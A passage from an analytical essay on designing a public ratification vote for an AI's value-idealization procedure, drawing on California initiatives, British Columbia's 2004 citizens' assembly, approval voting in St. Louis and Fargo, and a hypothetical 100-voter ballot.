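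The model assumes that voters care only about how far a text is from their own position. *The Common Good and Voter Polarization* (Kendall and Matsusaka, 2025) estimates from California propositions between 1986 and 2020 that 74% of voters also gave significant weight to the common good. If voters in a ratification vote did the same, a drafter could win with a text that seemed better for everyone, even if it was further from the median. That would reward careful drafting, and perhaps drafters who are good at sounding public-spirited.

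### Initiatives as a threat to legislatures

If the threat of a rival draft works, it should also work on a legislature that knows citizens can bypass it. Stein argues that citizens' groups can use the initiative as a bargaining chip, and that it has spurred California's legislature to act on nuclear safety, farm workers' safety and forests.

The forest case is the most informative. Voters rejected Proposition 130, a forest-protection initiative, in 1990. Its main backer then collected signatures to put it on the ballot again, but agreed not to submit them in return for a set of less stringent timber bills. If the initiative asked for more than the median voter wanted, the bargain may well have been closer to that voter's preference than either the initiative or existing law. But the sponsor and the politicians settled it without a public vote. If policies are compared only by their position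 on a single line, such a bargain is hard to distinguish from collusion.

These examples do not show how often a threat changes a law, since a legislature that acts after a threat might have acted anyway. Comparing American states with and without initiatives would give stronger evidence, but the states that adopted initiatives may differ in other ways. The comparison must also measure the right outcome. Lower spending in states with initiatives, for instance, would not show that their spending is closer to what the median voter wants.

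Larry Berg, a specialist on initiatives at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that collecting signatures for an initiative could cost more than $1 million, which made the process available mainly to big business. If only wealthy groups can credibly threaten an initiative, legislators may move toward those groups' positions, and the median voter may gain little.

### Propose or Vote

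Drafting can be open to people who cannot afford to file an initiative. Gersbach and Valkanova's *Voting with Random Proposers* (2024) analyses a series of votes in which a random draw decides who proposes next. It finds that even self-interested proposers have a strong incentive to offer the majority-preferred option. Gersbach's *Propose or Vote* (2025) tries to get the same result with a single round of voting, in which anyone who wants to propose must give up their right to vote.

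Each member of a group chooses whether to propose or to vote. If only one person proposes, that proposal takes effect automatically. If several do, two of the proposals are drawn at random, and those who chose to vote decide between them. A coin toss breaks a tie. If nobody proposes, one member's favourite is drawn at random.

Gersbach assumes that positions lie on a single line and that everyone knows everyone else's favourite. In his model, people's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the result and their favourite, and anyone who would do equally well either way keeps their vote. He proves that when the number of members is odd, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member proposes, meaning that nobody would gain by changing only their own choice.

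Suppose five people prefer positions 10, 30, 50, 70 and 95. The person at 50 proposes 50, and it takes effect. If the person at 95 also made a proposal, they would lose the vote and gain nothing. If the person at 50 proposed nothing, the random draw might pick 10 or 95. So the majority-preferred option wins without a vote.

With an even number of members, there is an equilibrium in which the two nearest the middle both propose and each has an equal chance of winning, but it is not always the only one. In Gersbach's counterexample, moved here to the 0-to-100 scale, four members are at 10, 20, 80 and 90. The two at the ends propose their favourites, and the other two vote. Each voter picks the closer proposal, so the vote is tied and a coin toss decides between 10 and 90.

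None of the four can do better by changing only their own choice. If the person at 10 withdrew, 90 would win for certain. To beat 90, they would have to attract the voter at 80 by proposing something above 70, which would leave them with a dissatisfaction of at least 3,600, compared with an average of 3,200 from the coin toss. If the person at 20 proposed as well, only the person at 80 could vote, and 90 would win two times in three unless the new proposal was also above 70. Yet on the same measure, all four would prefer 50 to the coin toss.

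When the group has an odd number of members, Gersbach rules out equilibria with exactly two proposers, but needs further restrictions to rule out those with three or more. He therefore revises the procedure to add an artificial voter, with a randomly chosen favourite, if the number of members is even. All the proposals face one another in turn until one is left. Under this procedure, the only equilibrium is the one in which the median member proposes.

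The assumption about knowledge is the hardest to meet in a public vote, because nobody in an electorate of millions knows that they are the median voter. Gersbach knows of no existing procedure with all these features, but he mentions partial parallels, such as delegates from American territories, who can introduce bills in the House of Representatives but cannot vote on their final passage.

His proof does not cover the sample ballot, because those voters' rankings do not fit on a line. Still, D, the option to wait 20 years, does better under this procedure than it did under the lone drafter. If one supporter of each option proposes, there are six equally likely pairs. D wins three of them, B wins two, C wins one and A wins none.

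A disciplined group could exploit this version. If all 36 supporters of A proposed it, and B, C and D had one proposer each, there would be an 85% chance that both selected texts were A. A's supporters would lose their votes by proposing, but would rarely need them. The revised procedure is safer because D would face each rival in a separate vote and win every time.

### Two or three funded teams

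The organizers of a ratification vote could also pay a few teams to draft competing procedures. Suppose three teams each write the kind of procedure they know best. The result could easily be A, B and C, the same menu the lone drafter wanted. If each voter marks one option, A wins again. With deciding questions, B wins if a majority also prefers it to the fallback.

D would be missing because every team has a reason to want some procedure adopted. The teams may compete fiercely over the details but agree on the question that matters most to these voters, whether to choose a procedure now. The organizers could pay a fourth team to argue for waiting, but only if they had already thought of that option.

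Separate offices are therefore not enough to make teams independent. If the AI's developer funds them all and can withdraw the money, each team has a reason to avoid a procedure that the developer dislikes. An independent body could set the grants before drafting starts and pay them regardless of what the teams write. Rules could bar people from working for two teams, or from taking a job with the developer soon afterwards.

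Shared training is harder to deal with. Few people have worked on how to idealize human values, and drafters who learned the subject from the same teachers may regard the same questions as settled. One team could come from other fields, such as law or anthropology, with technical advisers who answer questions but do not write the text. A panel chosen by lot would reduce the overlap in training further.

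If every team uses the same AI drafting tool, the tool could bias all the drafts at once, and this does more damage when the teams already think alike. Suppose three teams would have written drafts at 30, 50 and 70 without the tool, and the tool pushes each one up by 25 points, to 55, 75 and 95. Voters can still get 55. If the teams would have written 45, 50 and 55, the drafts end up at 70, 75 and 80, and the best the median voter can get is 70.

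Using models from different companies might reduce this risk, though the companies may have trained them on much of the same text. Before anyone opens a drafting tool, the teams could also decide in writing whose wishes count and how to combine them. Afterwards, reviewers could look for clauses that appear in every draft but that no team argued for. Such a clause might be there because it is right, but the teams should have to explain it.

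### How a developer could sponsor a decoy

A developer that wanted a particular result could fund a decoy, a draft it did not want to win, and the best decoy would depend on the ballot rule. If each voter marks one option and the developer wants A, it could fund the team that writes C to split the vote against A further. It would do best to give the money through a foundation with a neutral name.

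Under California's highest-vote rule, a decoy works best when few voters object to it. Suppose D is on the ballot with 86 yes votes, and the developer wants to keep the fallback, under which it decides everything alone. The developer sponsors a measure that leaves its powers intact but requires it to consult the public and publish a yearly report. If 90 voters think this is better than the fallback, both measures pass and the developer's weaker one prevails because it has more votes. If the courts treated the two as rival schemes, D would fall entirely, even if all 86 of its supporters preferred it to the developer's measure.

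Such a text might need very little campaigning, judging by Proposition 73, which won without an office or an advertisement. Voters rejected Proposition 104, by contrast, after a campaign that made the insurers' involvement obvious. A rule requiring sponsors to disclose their spending would expose a decoy like 104 more easily than one like 73. The developer could also afford several attempts, since drafting a procedure would cost little compared with the value of controlling a very capable AI.

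Stein wants courts to examine the intentions of people who draft rival initiatives. That might work when somebody finds a memorandum like the one about Big Green, but most sponsors will be more careful, and Kopp's lawsuit shows that a text can both obstruct a rival and express what its author believes. A deciding question between D and the weaker text avoids the problem of motive, because the 86 voters who prefer D could choose it regardless of who had paid for the other one.

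## British Columbia 2004: randomly chosen citizens as drafters

Petitioners, expert panels and funded teams all have views of their own or somebody paying them. An organizer could instead give the drafting to people who didn't seek the job, such as a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected residents study a question, deliberate and make recommendations. In 2004 British Columbia, Canada, asked such an assembly whether to replace the province's electoral system and, if so, with what.

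Under the existing system, the candidate with the most votes in each district won its only seat. In 1996 the New Democrats won most of the seats although the Liberals had more votes, and in 2001 the Liberals won 77 of the 79 seats with 58% of the vote. The Liberals had promised in opposition to hand the question of electoral reform to citizens, and they kept the promise even after that victory. *But Is It for Real?* (Lang, 2007) is based on 18 months of fieldwork, during which Lang attended all but one of the assembly's weekend meetings and interviewed about a third of its members.

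The legislature approved the plan unanimously, and any new system the assembly recommended would automatically go to a referendum. British Columbia's government thus gave up the power to change the assembly's proposal before it knew what the proposal would be. In Newfoundland, the National Convention could only advise the British government, which then changed the convention's menu.

### From 23,034 letters to 160 members

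The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly's *Making Every Vote Count* (2004) records how the staff recruited the members from the voters' list.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Received a letter | 23,034 |
| Replied that they were interested | 1,715 |
| Received an invitation to a selection meeting | 1,441 |
| Attended | 964 |
| Stayed in the draw after hearing what it involved | 914 |
| Drawn as members | 158 |

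The staff drew one man and one woman by lot from each of the 79 districts. None of the Aboriginal candidates was drawn, so the chair, Jack Blaney, a former university president, added two of them, also by lot. People who held elected office or a paid party post could not take part.

The draw was random, but it included only about 4% of the people who received a letter. Lang found that the members liked learning and were more active in their communities than most people. They also had somewhat more education than average. Visible minorities made up 11% of the assembly but 22% of the province. The share of people over 70 was half as large among those who replied as among the province's adults.

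This kind of volunteering could matter a good deal for a ratification vote. On the sample ballot, 22 of the 100 voters rank D, the option to wait 20 years, first. If D's supporters were half as likely as everyone else to volunteer for a year of weekends, they would make up only about 12% of the assembly. An organizer could balance the draw by opinion as well as by age and district, but few people have an opinion on idealization procedures before studying them.

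### A year of weekends

The members met for six weekends between January and March 2004 to learn about electoral systems. Ken Carty and Campbell Sharman, political scientists at the University of British Columbia, gave most of the lectures, and graduate students led small discussion groups. On average, members rated how well informed they felt about electoral systems at 4.3 out of 10 at the start and 9.11 at the end, though these are self-ratings rather than test scores. Attendance never fell below 95%, and only one member withdrew all year.

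In May and June, panels of members heard presentations from 363 people at 50 public hearings. The assembly also received 1,603 written submissions. In the autumn the members met for another six weekends to decide. They chose the three values that mattered most to them: effective local representation, a wide choice for voters, and a legislature whose seats reflect the parties' shares of the vote. Two kinds of electoral system fitted all three. Under the single transferable vote (STV), each district elects several members and voters rank the candidates. Under mixed-member proportional representation (MMP), voters elect one local member per district and also vote for a party. Extra seats filled from party lists then bring each party's share of seats close to its share of the vote.

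The members designed a version of each system and then voted by secret ballot.

| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | MMP or STV? | STV, 123 to 31 |
| 24 October | Keep the current system? | No, 142 to 11 |
| 24 October | Recommend STV to the public? | Yes, 146 to 7 |

The public hearings had instead favored MMP, which featured in 181 presentations to STV's 23, partly because a nurses' union and Green Party campaigners gave much the same pro-MMP talk at several meetings. Lang reports that some members discounted these talks because the speakers could not answer detailed questions about MMP. A campaign that would do well at collecting signatures therefore gained little here, which is encouraging if organized groups are a concern. But few of the members Lang interviewed said the hearings had given them any new argument, so the hearings were a weak substitute for a right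 of nomination.

### Did the staff lead the members?

The government seems to have stayed out of the assembly's work. Lang reports that the premier told his party's legislators to stay away, and that politicians came to the assembly's own meetings only for the opening and closing ceremonies. The staff had more influence. They planned the lectures, arranged the speakers and made the final decisions on procedure, and some critics accused them of steering the members toward STV.

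*Agenda-setting in deliberative forums* (Lang 2008) distinguishes three ways control of an agenda can shape a result. It can keep a problem out of the discussion, rule out a course of action, or build a bias into the way a group decides. British Columbia's process had something resembling each. The first was the mandate, which confined members to how votes become seats, so they could only pass on complaints they had heard about party discipline and other matters. The other two concern the choice between STV and MMP.

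The mandate did not say whether the assembly could recommend a larger legislature. The staff told members to keep to 79 seats, and several members later told Lang that this had probably favoured STV. Under the assembly's version of MMP, 60% of the seats would have been local. That would have left about 47 districts, on average two-thirds larger than before, in a province where some were already enormous. The complaint is plausible, but the limit also made STV harder to accept, because STV would have merged two or three rural districts into one.

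The staff also recommended designing STV first, because it required about five decisions, compared with 15 or 16 for MMP, and they thought an early success would encourage the members. The members finished STV by lunchtime on the Sunday and went home pleased. Two weeks later they struggled with MMP and left it as an outline, to be completed only if they chose it. The order may have made STV look better. But MMP would have been more complicated in either order, and the order alone probably doesn't explain a margin of 92 votes.

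There is also good evidence that members thought for themselves. The lecturers presented stable one-party government as the greatest virtue of the existing system. Members objected that such a government could impose its will on people between elections, and every discussion group ranked strong majority government as the least important value. The assembly rejected MMP even though several Canadian expert panels had recommended it, so members were not deferring to experts in general. The lecturers refused to reveal their own preferences even when members asked, and most of the members Lang interviewed felt the decision was theirs.

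Patrick Fournier and four co-authors reached a similar conclusion in *When Citizens Decide* (2011), which compares assemblies on electoral reform in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands. They found little sign that staff, parties or interest groups had led the members to their decisions. Two of the co-authors had worked for the assemblies, Carty as chief research officer in British Columbia and Jonathan Rose as academic director in Ontario. Both knew the assemblies well but were judging their own work, so Lang's fieldwork is the more independent evidence.

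Ontario's assembly of 2006–07 had 103 members and a chair, and followed much the same plan. It recommended MMP and enlarging the legislature from 107 seats to 129. This fits the suspicion that the 79-seat ruling mattered in British Columbia. But the two provinces also differed in staff, parties and geography, and a single comparison cannot separate these causes.

### One recommendation and three referendums

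British Columbians voted on STV in May 2005. To pass, it needed 60% of the vote across the province and a majority in 60% of the districts. It won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but failed because it received only about 57.7% of the total vote. Lang puts the total at 57.3%.

Two polls in the last three weeks before the referendum found that two-thirds of people knew little or nothing about it. According to survey research that Lang cites, people who knew something about the assembly were more likely to vote yes. Some voters may therefore have relied on the judgement of people like themselves instead of studying the proposal.

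The government held a second vote in May 2009, with public money for both campaigns and a map of the proposed districts. This time only about 39% chose STV. Ontario's voters had already rejected their assembly's proposal in October 2007, when about 37% supported it. Evidently, voters who did not take part in an assembly may reject its proposal even when its members are almost unanimous.

This kind of gap is awkward for a vote on idealizing values. An assembly is a small, real version of procedure B, in which a simulated representative panel deliberates at length. British Columbia's members learned a great deal, talked for a year and agreed on something that most of the public later rejected. Perhaps the public would have agreed if it had learned as much, or perhaps a year together gave the members a taste for reform that other people would not share. Yudkowsky's notion of distance, the difficulty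 of explaining a result to people as they are now, describes the problem but doesn't settle which explanation is right. Members who enjoyed deliberating might also favour B more than other voters do, because they had seen deliberation work.

In all three referendums, voters chose between one proposal and the existing system. A British Columbian who wanted MMP had to accept STV or keep a system that the assembly had rejected by 142 to 11. The assembly was more representative than a school superintendent, but it had the same monopoly over the proposal. Its members discussed several systems in detail, then chose the one the public would vote on.

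### What an assembly would need to write a menu

Wagenaar (2023), in *Amending and Extending Referendum Ballots*, discusses the alternative, in which an assembly writes several proposals and the electorate chooses among them. She and a colleague suggested it in 2021, and two years later she reported that nobody had yet tried it, even though Wagenaar (2021), in *Voting beyond vetoing*, counts more than a hundred national votes with several options. She thinks local referendums, the most common kind in the Netherlands, are a good place to experiment.

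Parts of the idea have precedents. In 1990 a committee of Oregon legislators drew up four options for school funding after hearings with randomly selected residents. New Zealand put four alternative electoral systems to its voters in 1992, including MMP and STV, so the subject of British Columbia's referendum was not too difficult for a longer ballot. In 2018 British Columbia asked voters to rank three proportional systems, but this time the government wrote the list after a public questionnaire. In these cases, politicians or officials decided the final menu.

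An organizer who wanted to hand that control to an assembly would first have to change its task. Most assemblies, including British Columbia's, work towards agreement, but one that writes a menu would need to protect disagreement until the end. Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, argues that assemblies' conclusions look tidy because organizers make them so, through framing, clustering, moderation, voting and shortage of time. British Columbia's members noticed this when their discussion groups began by reporting majority views back to the full assembly. Members complained that the reports left out minorities, so they dropped group reports altogether.

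It would also need a rule that lets a minority put an option on the ballot. If a majority decides, an option that most members dislike never appears. A rule that admitted any option backed by a fifth of the members would have put MMP before the public, since MMP got 31 of 154 votes, the minimum needed to reach a fifth.

The threshold level can decide the vote. Suppose an assembly has the same preferences as the 100 voters in the sample ballot, each member supports only their first choice, and each voter then marks one option.

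| Support an option needs among members | Menu | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 18% or less | A, B, C, D | A |
| 19% to 22% | A, B, D | D |
| 23% or 24% | A, B | B |
| 25% to 36% | A | A, unless voters reject it |
| More than 36% | nothing | none |

The threshold should therefore be low and set before the members are known. A low threshold also reduces the risk that an option is excluded by chance. In a randomly drawn assembly of 160, an option with 22% support among the public would fall below a 20% threshold about a quarter of the time. With a 10% threshold, all four options would almost always qualify, though a ballot with four options needs a better rule than letting each voter mark only one.

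Members would have little reason to write a good version of an option they dislike. The simplest remedy is to let each option's supporters draft it and write its summary, with technical help, while everyone else may criticize the text but not change it. British Columbia's 31 supporters of MMP could have completed their outline this way. Option C has the fewest supporters on the sample ballot, about 29 members in an assembly of 160, which should be enough to do the work.

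The assembly would also have to decide whether to announce which option it preferred. British Columbia's experience in 2005 suggests that an announcement could sway many voters who had not read the texts, and the menu would then work more like a single recommendation. But hiding the result of the assembly's vote would keep useful information from voters, and 160 people would be unlikely to keep it secret. Publishing the full count seems better, so that voters can see how large each minority was.

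### Learning idealization from people with a favourite

Most of the British Columbia members Lang interviewed had not known before they joined that other electoral systems existed. But electoral systems are an old subject with an established textbook. The assembly gave each member a copy, and two lecturers could explain the main families of systems without showing a preference. Idealization procedures have no comparable literature, and most people who could explain coherent extrapolated volition have argued for or against it. Members of an assembly on idealization would depend heavily on those people.

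Suppose the instructors teach A, B and C because those are the procedures they know. If the members then compare the options in pairs, as British Columbia's did, they choose B, but they would choose D if the instructors had explained it too. D would easily qualify for a menu with a low threshold, but only if somebody had mentioned it.

The members could also eliminate D when they choose their values. British Columbia's members ruled out whole families of systems by agreeing on three features that any new system must have. If an assembly on idealization adopted "well informed", "reflective" and "includes everyone", D would fail on all three, just as it would fail a clerk's checklist for complete procedures. D would do better if the list included how easily people could correct a mistake.

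**Opposing instructors.** An organizer could hire instructors who openly disagree instead of trying to keep the teaching neutral. Members would hear each procedure explained by someone who believed in it and each objection from someone who held it. The organizer would need to divide lecture time carefully, because British Columbia's members rated the staff's lectures as the most useful way of learning, at 6.3 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for their online forum. But opposing instructors only help with questions on which they disagree. Advocates of A, B and C could argue for six weekends without asking whether to wait, and competing teams of drafters might do the same.

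British Columbia's members asked for more information about the province's population and falling turnout, and the staff found two experts. The staff did this as a favour, since members had no right to demand it. A rule could create such a right by letting any 16 of 160 members call a witness, even one whom the staff or the majority did not want to hear. D's supporters would have enough members to use this rule even if they had volunteered at half the usual rate.

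The right works best for members who already doubt what they have heard. Others may not know whom to call, and public hearings could help them. In British Columbia, speakers in 12 presentations proposed adding "none of the above" to ballots, which the lectures had not covered. Someone at a hearing on idealization would probably ask why the AI should idealize anybody's values yet, and a few members could then bring that person back to address the whole assembly. British Columbia had a similar step. A randomly selected committee chose nine presentations for everyone to hear again, but it aimed for balance among the systems members were already considering.

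Two assemblies could study the same question with different instructors and no contact. If one produced A, B and C and the other produced A, B and D, the organizer would have reason to suspect bias in the teaching, but not proof. With a 20% threshold, two assemblies with identical teaching would disagree about admitting D more than a third of the time, simply because their members were chosen at random. A 10% threshold would make the comparison much more informative, since chance would then rarely exclude any option on this ballot.

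The organizer would still have to choose how to combine the two menus, which would give them new power. If only the options on both lists went forward, voters would choose between A and B, and B would win. If every option on either list went forward, all four would be on the ballot, and the winner would depend on the ballot rule, as it would if petitioners added D. Including every option is safer because it corrects an omission by either set of instructors, but the organizer should announce this method before the assemblies start.

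Shared training is as much of a problem here as it is with competing drafting teams, because both assemblies could leave out the same thing and give the organizer false confidence.

None of these safeguards shows how much the teachers influenced the members, but recordings would help. *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy* analysed more than 380,000 spoken words from Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016–2018 to trace which topics came up in expert testimony, in questions and in the rest of the sessions. Outsiders could analyse recordings of an assembly on idealization in the same way, and look for clauses in the final drafts that members took from a lecture without discussing them.

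### Splitting the work among several bodies

Terrill Bouricius, a former Vermont legislator, has proposed a more thorough check on whoever runs an assembly. In *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* (2013), he divides lawmaking among several bodies so that nobody controls the whole process. One randomly chosen council decides which subjects need a law. Small panels of volunteers write proposals, and a randomly chosen review panel studies them and produces a finished bill. A fresh jury of several hundred randomly chosen people then hears arguments for and against the bill and decides by secret ballot, without debating it. Two further councils set the procedures and oversee the staff.

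British Columbia's assembly chose its criteria, designed the systems and picked the winner, with the same staff throughout. Anyone who controlled the staff or won over a few persuasive members could have influenced every stage. In Bouricius's design, the people who write a text cannot adopt it, so a draft that serves a special interest has to get past two other groups with no attachment to it. His jurors serve briefly and do not know in advance which bill they will judge, so they are hard to lobby.

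This plan would need changes for a ratification vote. The public would replace the final jury, and the review panel would have to review several texts instead of one. For the sample ballot, the council that sets the agenda would decide whether the question was "which procedure?" or "which procedure, if any, for now?" The second wording allows for D. Volunteers would then draft A, B, C and D, so outsiders could take part without a signature campaign. The council responsible for procedures would choose the admission threshold and the ballot rule before anyone had seen the drafts.

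The weak point is the review panel. It would have to cut the volunteers' drafts to a short menu, which would give it the same power to exclude options that New Zealand's flag panel had, though its members would be chosen by lot. A minority threshold would limit that power. Dividing the work among four bodies also protects against capture only if they do not all learn from the same experts. Otherwise, they would be little safer than a single assembly and would cost more.

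### Time and cost

British Columbia's assembly had a budget of C$5.5 million, or about C$34,000 per member. Members received C$150 for each meeting day. If they met for two days on each of 13 weekends (12 for learning and deciding, and one in June to discuss the hearings), these payments totaled C$624,000, about a ninth of the budget. Most of the money must have gone to staff, travel, hotels, recruitment and hearings.

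A menu would take longer to write than a single recommendation. Members designed STV in one weekend and half-designed MMP in another. An assembly drafting four procedures would need 18 weekends if it spent two on each procedure, six on learning, one on discussing the hearings, and three on admitting options and checking the texts. The following estimates assume that total cost rises with the number of weekends and that Canadian prices have risen by about 60% since 2004.

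| Design | Weekends | Cost in 2004 | Cost at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation, as in British Columbia | 13 | C$5.5 million | C$9 million |
| One assembly, menu of four | 18 | C$7.6 million | C$12 million |
| Two assemblies in parallel | 18 each | C$15.2 million | C$24 million |

These are rough figures for a province with one main working language. A country with several would need interpreters in every discussion group, and a worldwide assembly would need them for almost every conversation. Even so, the parallel assemblies would cost about as much as New Zealand's whole flag project, including the votes. Members would give up more than the budget shows, since C$150 a day is poor pay for a year of weekends. A higher rate might bring in people who could not otherwise afford to volunteer.

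Time could be the harder limit. The legislature voted for the assembly in April 2003, members began work in January 2004, and the public voted in May 2005, just over two years after the legislature did. The staff thought they could have recruited faster with a larger first mailing and a shorter deadline for replies, but that would save only weeks. An organizer who wanted a result within six months would have to shorten the learning phase, which would make members depend more on whoever taught them.

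## St. Louis and Puerto Rico: ballots that allow several choices or none

An assembly could put all four options of the sample ballot on its menu, and A would still win if each voter marked only one. A different ballot might prevent this. An approval ballot lets voters mark every option they accept, a runoff gives them a second vote between the two leading options, and a "none of the above" option lets them reject the whole menu. St. Louis, Missouri, elects its mayor with an approval ballot and a runoff. The U.S. territory of Puerto Rico tried a "none of the above" option in 1998.

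### St. Louis

St. Louis adopted approval voting in November 2020 with 68% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri (2021)*. Voters in the March primary can mark as many candidates as they like, and the two with the most marks advance to an April runoff, according to the Associated Press. Candidates run without party labels. The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, argued in *St. Louis Voters Use New Approval Voting System in March Primary Election* (2021) that candidates had won earlier primaries with less than 33% of the vote because voters split along ideological and racial lines.

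The figures for the first two mayoral contests come from approval.vote's *St Louis, MO Mayor* (2021) and approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025).

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tishaura Jones | 57.0% | 33.2% |
| Cara Spencer | 46.4% | 68.2% |
| Lewis Reed | 38.6% | did not stand |
| Michael Butler | did not stand | 24.9% |
| Andrew Jones | 14.4% | 13.6% |
| Ballots | 44,571 | 34,945 |
| Average marks per ballot | 1.56 | 1.40 |
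| Winner of the runoff | Tishaura Jones | Cara Spencer |

MCI Maps' *“Approval Voting” in the St. Louis Mayoral Election* describes Jones and Spencer, who both reached the 2021 runoff, as the two most progressive candidates, so similar options can take both places in a runoff. The Riverfront Times (2021) reported that Aaron Hamlin, the center's director, was delighted that "the progressive vote in St. Louis was not split". He may have been right, but the totals don't show how people would have voted if they could choose only one candidate. Jones and Spencer might have come first and second anyway.

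In the more detailed 2025 records, two-thirds of voters marked only one candidate. About 14,600 people marked only Spencer, more than the 11,612 who marked Jones at all, so Spencer would very probably have led on an ordinary ballot too. Supporters of weaker candidates usually marked someone else as well. Only 16% of Butler's supporters marked him alone, compared with 58% for Jones and 61% for Spencer, who were front-runners.

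St. Louis voters were choosing among candidates whose records they knew, and they could replace a disappointing mayor four years later, as they did in 2025. People voting on four idealization procedures would know much less about their options and might be unable to undo their choice. A few places have used approval ballots for policies. Wagenaar lists Oregon's 1990 vote on school funding and a 2008 vote in the Dutch municipality of Duiven. But school funding is a familiar subject, and nobody knows how many options people would approve on an unfamiliar one.

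### Fargo and the state's ban

Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting by initiative in 2018 to elect its mayor and four city commissioners. There was no runoff, so the candidates with the most marks won. Gall (2025), in *Fargo's odd voting system banned by North Dakota Legislature*, reports that the city used the system in three elections and that winners' support rose from about 17% in 2018 to about 45% in 2024. This comparison overstates the gain, because a voter who marks several candidates raises several totals at once. The winners in 2024 had 46% and 44.5%, according to KFGO, so neither had marks from a majority of voters.

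North Dakota banned approval voting and ranked ballots in April 2025. The bill passed the Senate by 38 to 8, according to AM 1100 The Flag's *North Dakota Senate votes to prohibit ranked-choice, approval voting*. The previous governor had vetoed a similar ban in 2023, but his successor, Kelly Armstrong, signed this one because he wanted a consistent and efficient method across the state. Some legislators also thought the alternatives were ineffective. Secretary of State Michael Howe supported the ban, though he acknowledged that Fargo's elections had caused no problems. He worried that other cities would copy Fargo, as Minot Daily News' *ND moves closer to ban on alternative voting methods* (2025) reports.

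Supporters of approval voting said it reduced polarization because it gave candidates a reason to appeal to more people. Denise Kolpack, a city commissioner, called the method intuitive. In testimony published by the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025), a resident asked why legislators would negate the will of more than 30,000 Fargo voters. Uniform rules make elections easier to run and explain, but Howe's evidence suggests that the state was not fixing a fault in Fargo's elections.

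The ban is a warning for a ratification vote, because a body can change the result by changing the ballot rule, even if it never touches the menu. An organizer with good polls could work out which option would win under each rule, then choose the rule that favors their preferred option. The safest time to set the rule is before anyone has submitted an option, and no interested party should be able to change it afterwards.

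### How many options people mark

An approval ballot makes little difference if voters treat it as an ordinary one. In *Ballot Design Influence on Voting Behaviour*, Wagenaar, Jacobs and Van Der Meer describe a March 2020 experiment with 3,445 Dutch people that compared ballots on motorway speed limits. Some people approved options, some ranked them, and others answered a yes-or-no question on each proposal and then a deciding question, as in Bern.

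One set of groups considered speed limits of 100, 120 and 130 km/h, where 130 was the existing limit. On the approval ballot, 48% marked 120 and 21% marked 130. Wagenaar points out that 130 would have stayed in place under a rule that required a majority, although it had the least support of the three. Among people who ranked the limits, 120 won with 57% after votes for 130 went to those voters' next choices. When asked about 120 separately, 83% accepted it.

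Other groups compared three new schemes, such as a lower limit in rush hour only. On average, people marked 1.15 schemes on the approval ballot, ranked 2.48 on the ranking ballot, and accepted 2.21 in separate questions. One scheme was the most popular on the approval ballot, but another won when people ranked the schemes or compared them in pairs. Each ballot went to different people, so chance may explain some of these differences.

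Ballot design does not always change the winner. In 2018 Wagenaar surveyed 1,671 people just before a Dutch referendum on a new law for the intelligence services. She added two stricter versions of the law to the official choice between the new law and the old one. The strictest version won by every method she tried, with 35% of first choices and approval from 69% of respondents. Respondents marked 2.1 of the four options on average, far more than the drivers did in 2020. The survey also made them rank all four, which may have led them to consider their second choices.

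### The sample ballot with D on it

Suppose D, the option to wait 20 years, has reached the ballot by petition or with an assembly's help. The same 100 voters produce three different winners.

| Rule | First count | Last count | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark each, most marks wins | A 36, B 24, D 22, C 18 | none | A |
| One mark each, top-two runoff | A 36, B 24, D 22, C 18 | B 64, A 36 | B |
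| One mark each, drop the last option and vote again | A 36, B 24, D 22, C 18 | D 64, A 36 | D |
| Approval, everyone marks one, top-two runoff | A 36, B 24, D 22, C 18 | B 64, A 36 | B |
| Approval, everyone marks two, top-two runoff | D 100, A 36, B 35, C 29 | D 64, A 36 | D |

In the second row, D misses the runoff by two marks, although it is the majority-preferred option. D wins if options are dropped one at a time, as Britain did in Newfoundland. If everyone marks their two favourites on the approval ballot, D gets a mark from all 100 voters, because every voter ranks it first or second.

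To win, D therefore needs both a suitable ballot and a place on the menu. If the menu has only A, B and C, the same approval ballot with two marks per voter elects B, which beats C in the runoff by 71 to 29.

The approval ballot can help D even if most voters mark only one option. If a third of each group marked a second choice, close to the share who marked more than one candidate in St. Louis in 2025, D would have 48 marks, A 36, B about 28 and C about 22. At the Dutch experiment's rate of 1.15 marks per voter, A would have 36, D about 34 and B about 26. D would still reach the runoff and win it, but under Fargo's rule, which has no runoff, A would win by about two marks.

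These figures assume that second marks come evenly from every group. If only D's own supporters marked a second option, B would rise to 35 and C to 29, and D would finish last with 22.

### Reasons to mark only one

B's supporters have the clearest reason to leave D unmarked. If D misses the runoff, B faces A and wins, but B would lose to D by 76 to 24. Marking D could therefore keep B from winning. The 11 supporters of D who rank B second have a similar reason to leave B unmarked, since B is D's main rival for a place in the runoff.

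A's supporters should do the opposite. A would lose a runoff against any of the other three by 64 to 36, and its supporters would rather lose to D than to B. If all 36 of them also marked D, D would have 58 marks without anyone else's help. But they would have to believe the polls over a campaign that told them A could still win. In St. Louis, supporters of a front-runner did not often think this way.

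Without a runoff, voters who mark only their favourite can elect the option they like least. Each group among the 64 voters who rank A last would like the others to mark its favourite while it marks nothing else. If every group marks only its own favourite, A wins with 36 votes. A's campaign could easily encourage this by urging everyone to stay loyal to their first choice. With a runoff, B would win instead, because all 64 prefer it to A.

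Even without any such calculation, voters may dislike giving their second choice as much help as their first. Wagenaar suggests this is why people in the experiment marked so few schemes, and advises letting voters rank the options when the rules require a majority. A voter might also mark only one option because the other descriptions were too hard to follow. On a ballot about idealization, that could be the most common reason for marking only one, and it would favour the procedure with the simplest summary.

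The main reason to mark more options is fear that another will win. People who dread A may mark B, C and D without worrying much about which of them wins. An approval ballot would therefore probably work better after a campaign that made voters afraid of a particular result, but organizers should not want voters to be afraid.

### Puerto Rico's "none of the above"

An approval ballot still limits voters to the drafter's options, but a ballot in Puerto Rico let voters reject them all. The territory has run its internal affairs since 1952 under an arrangement called commonwealth, and its parties disagree over whether to keep it, become a US state or seek independence. In a 1993 vote, commonwealth beat statehood by 48.6% to 46.3%. The governing New Progressive Party, which wanted statehood, organised another vote for December 1998.

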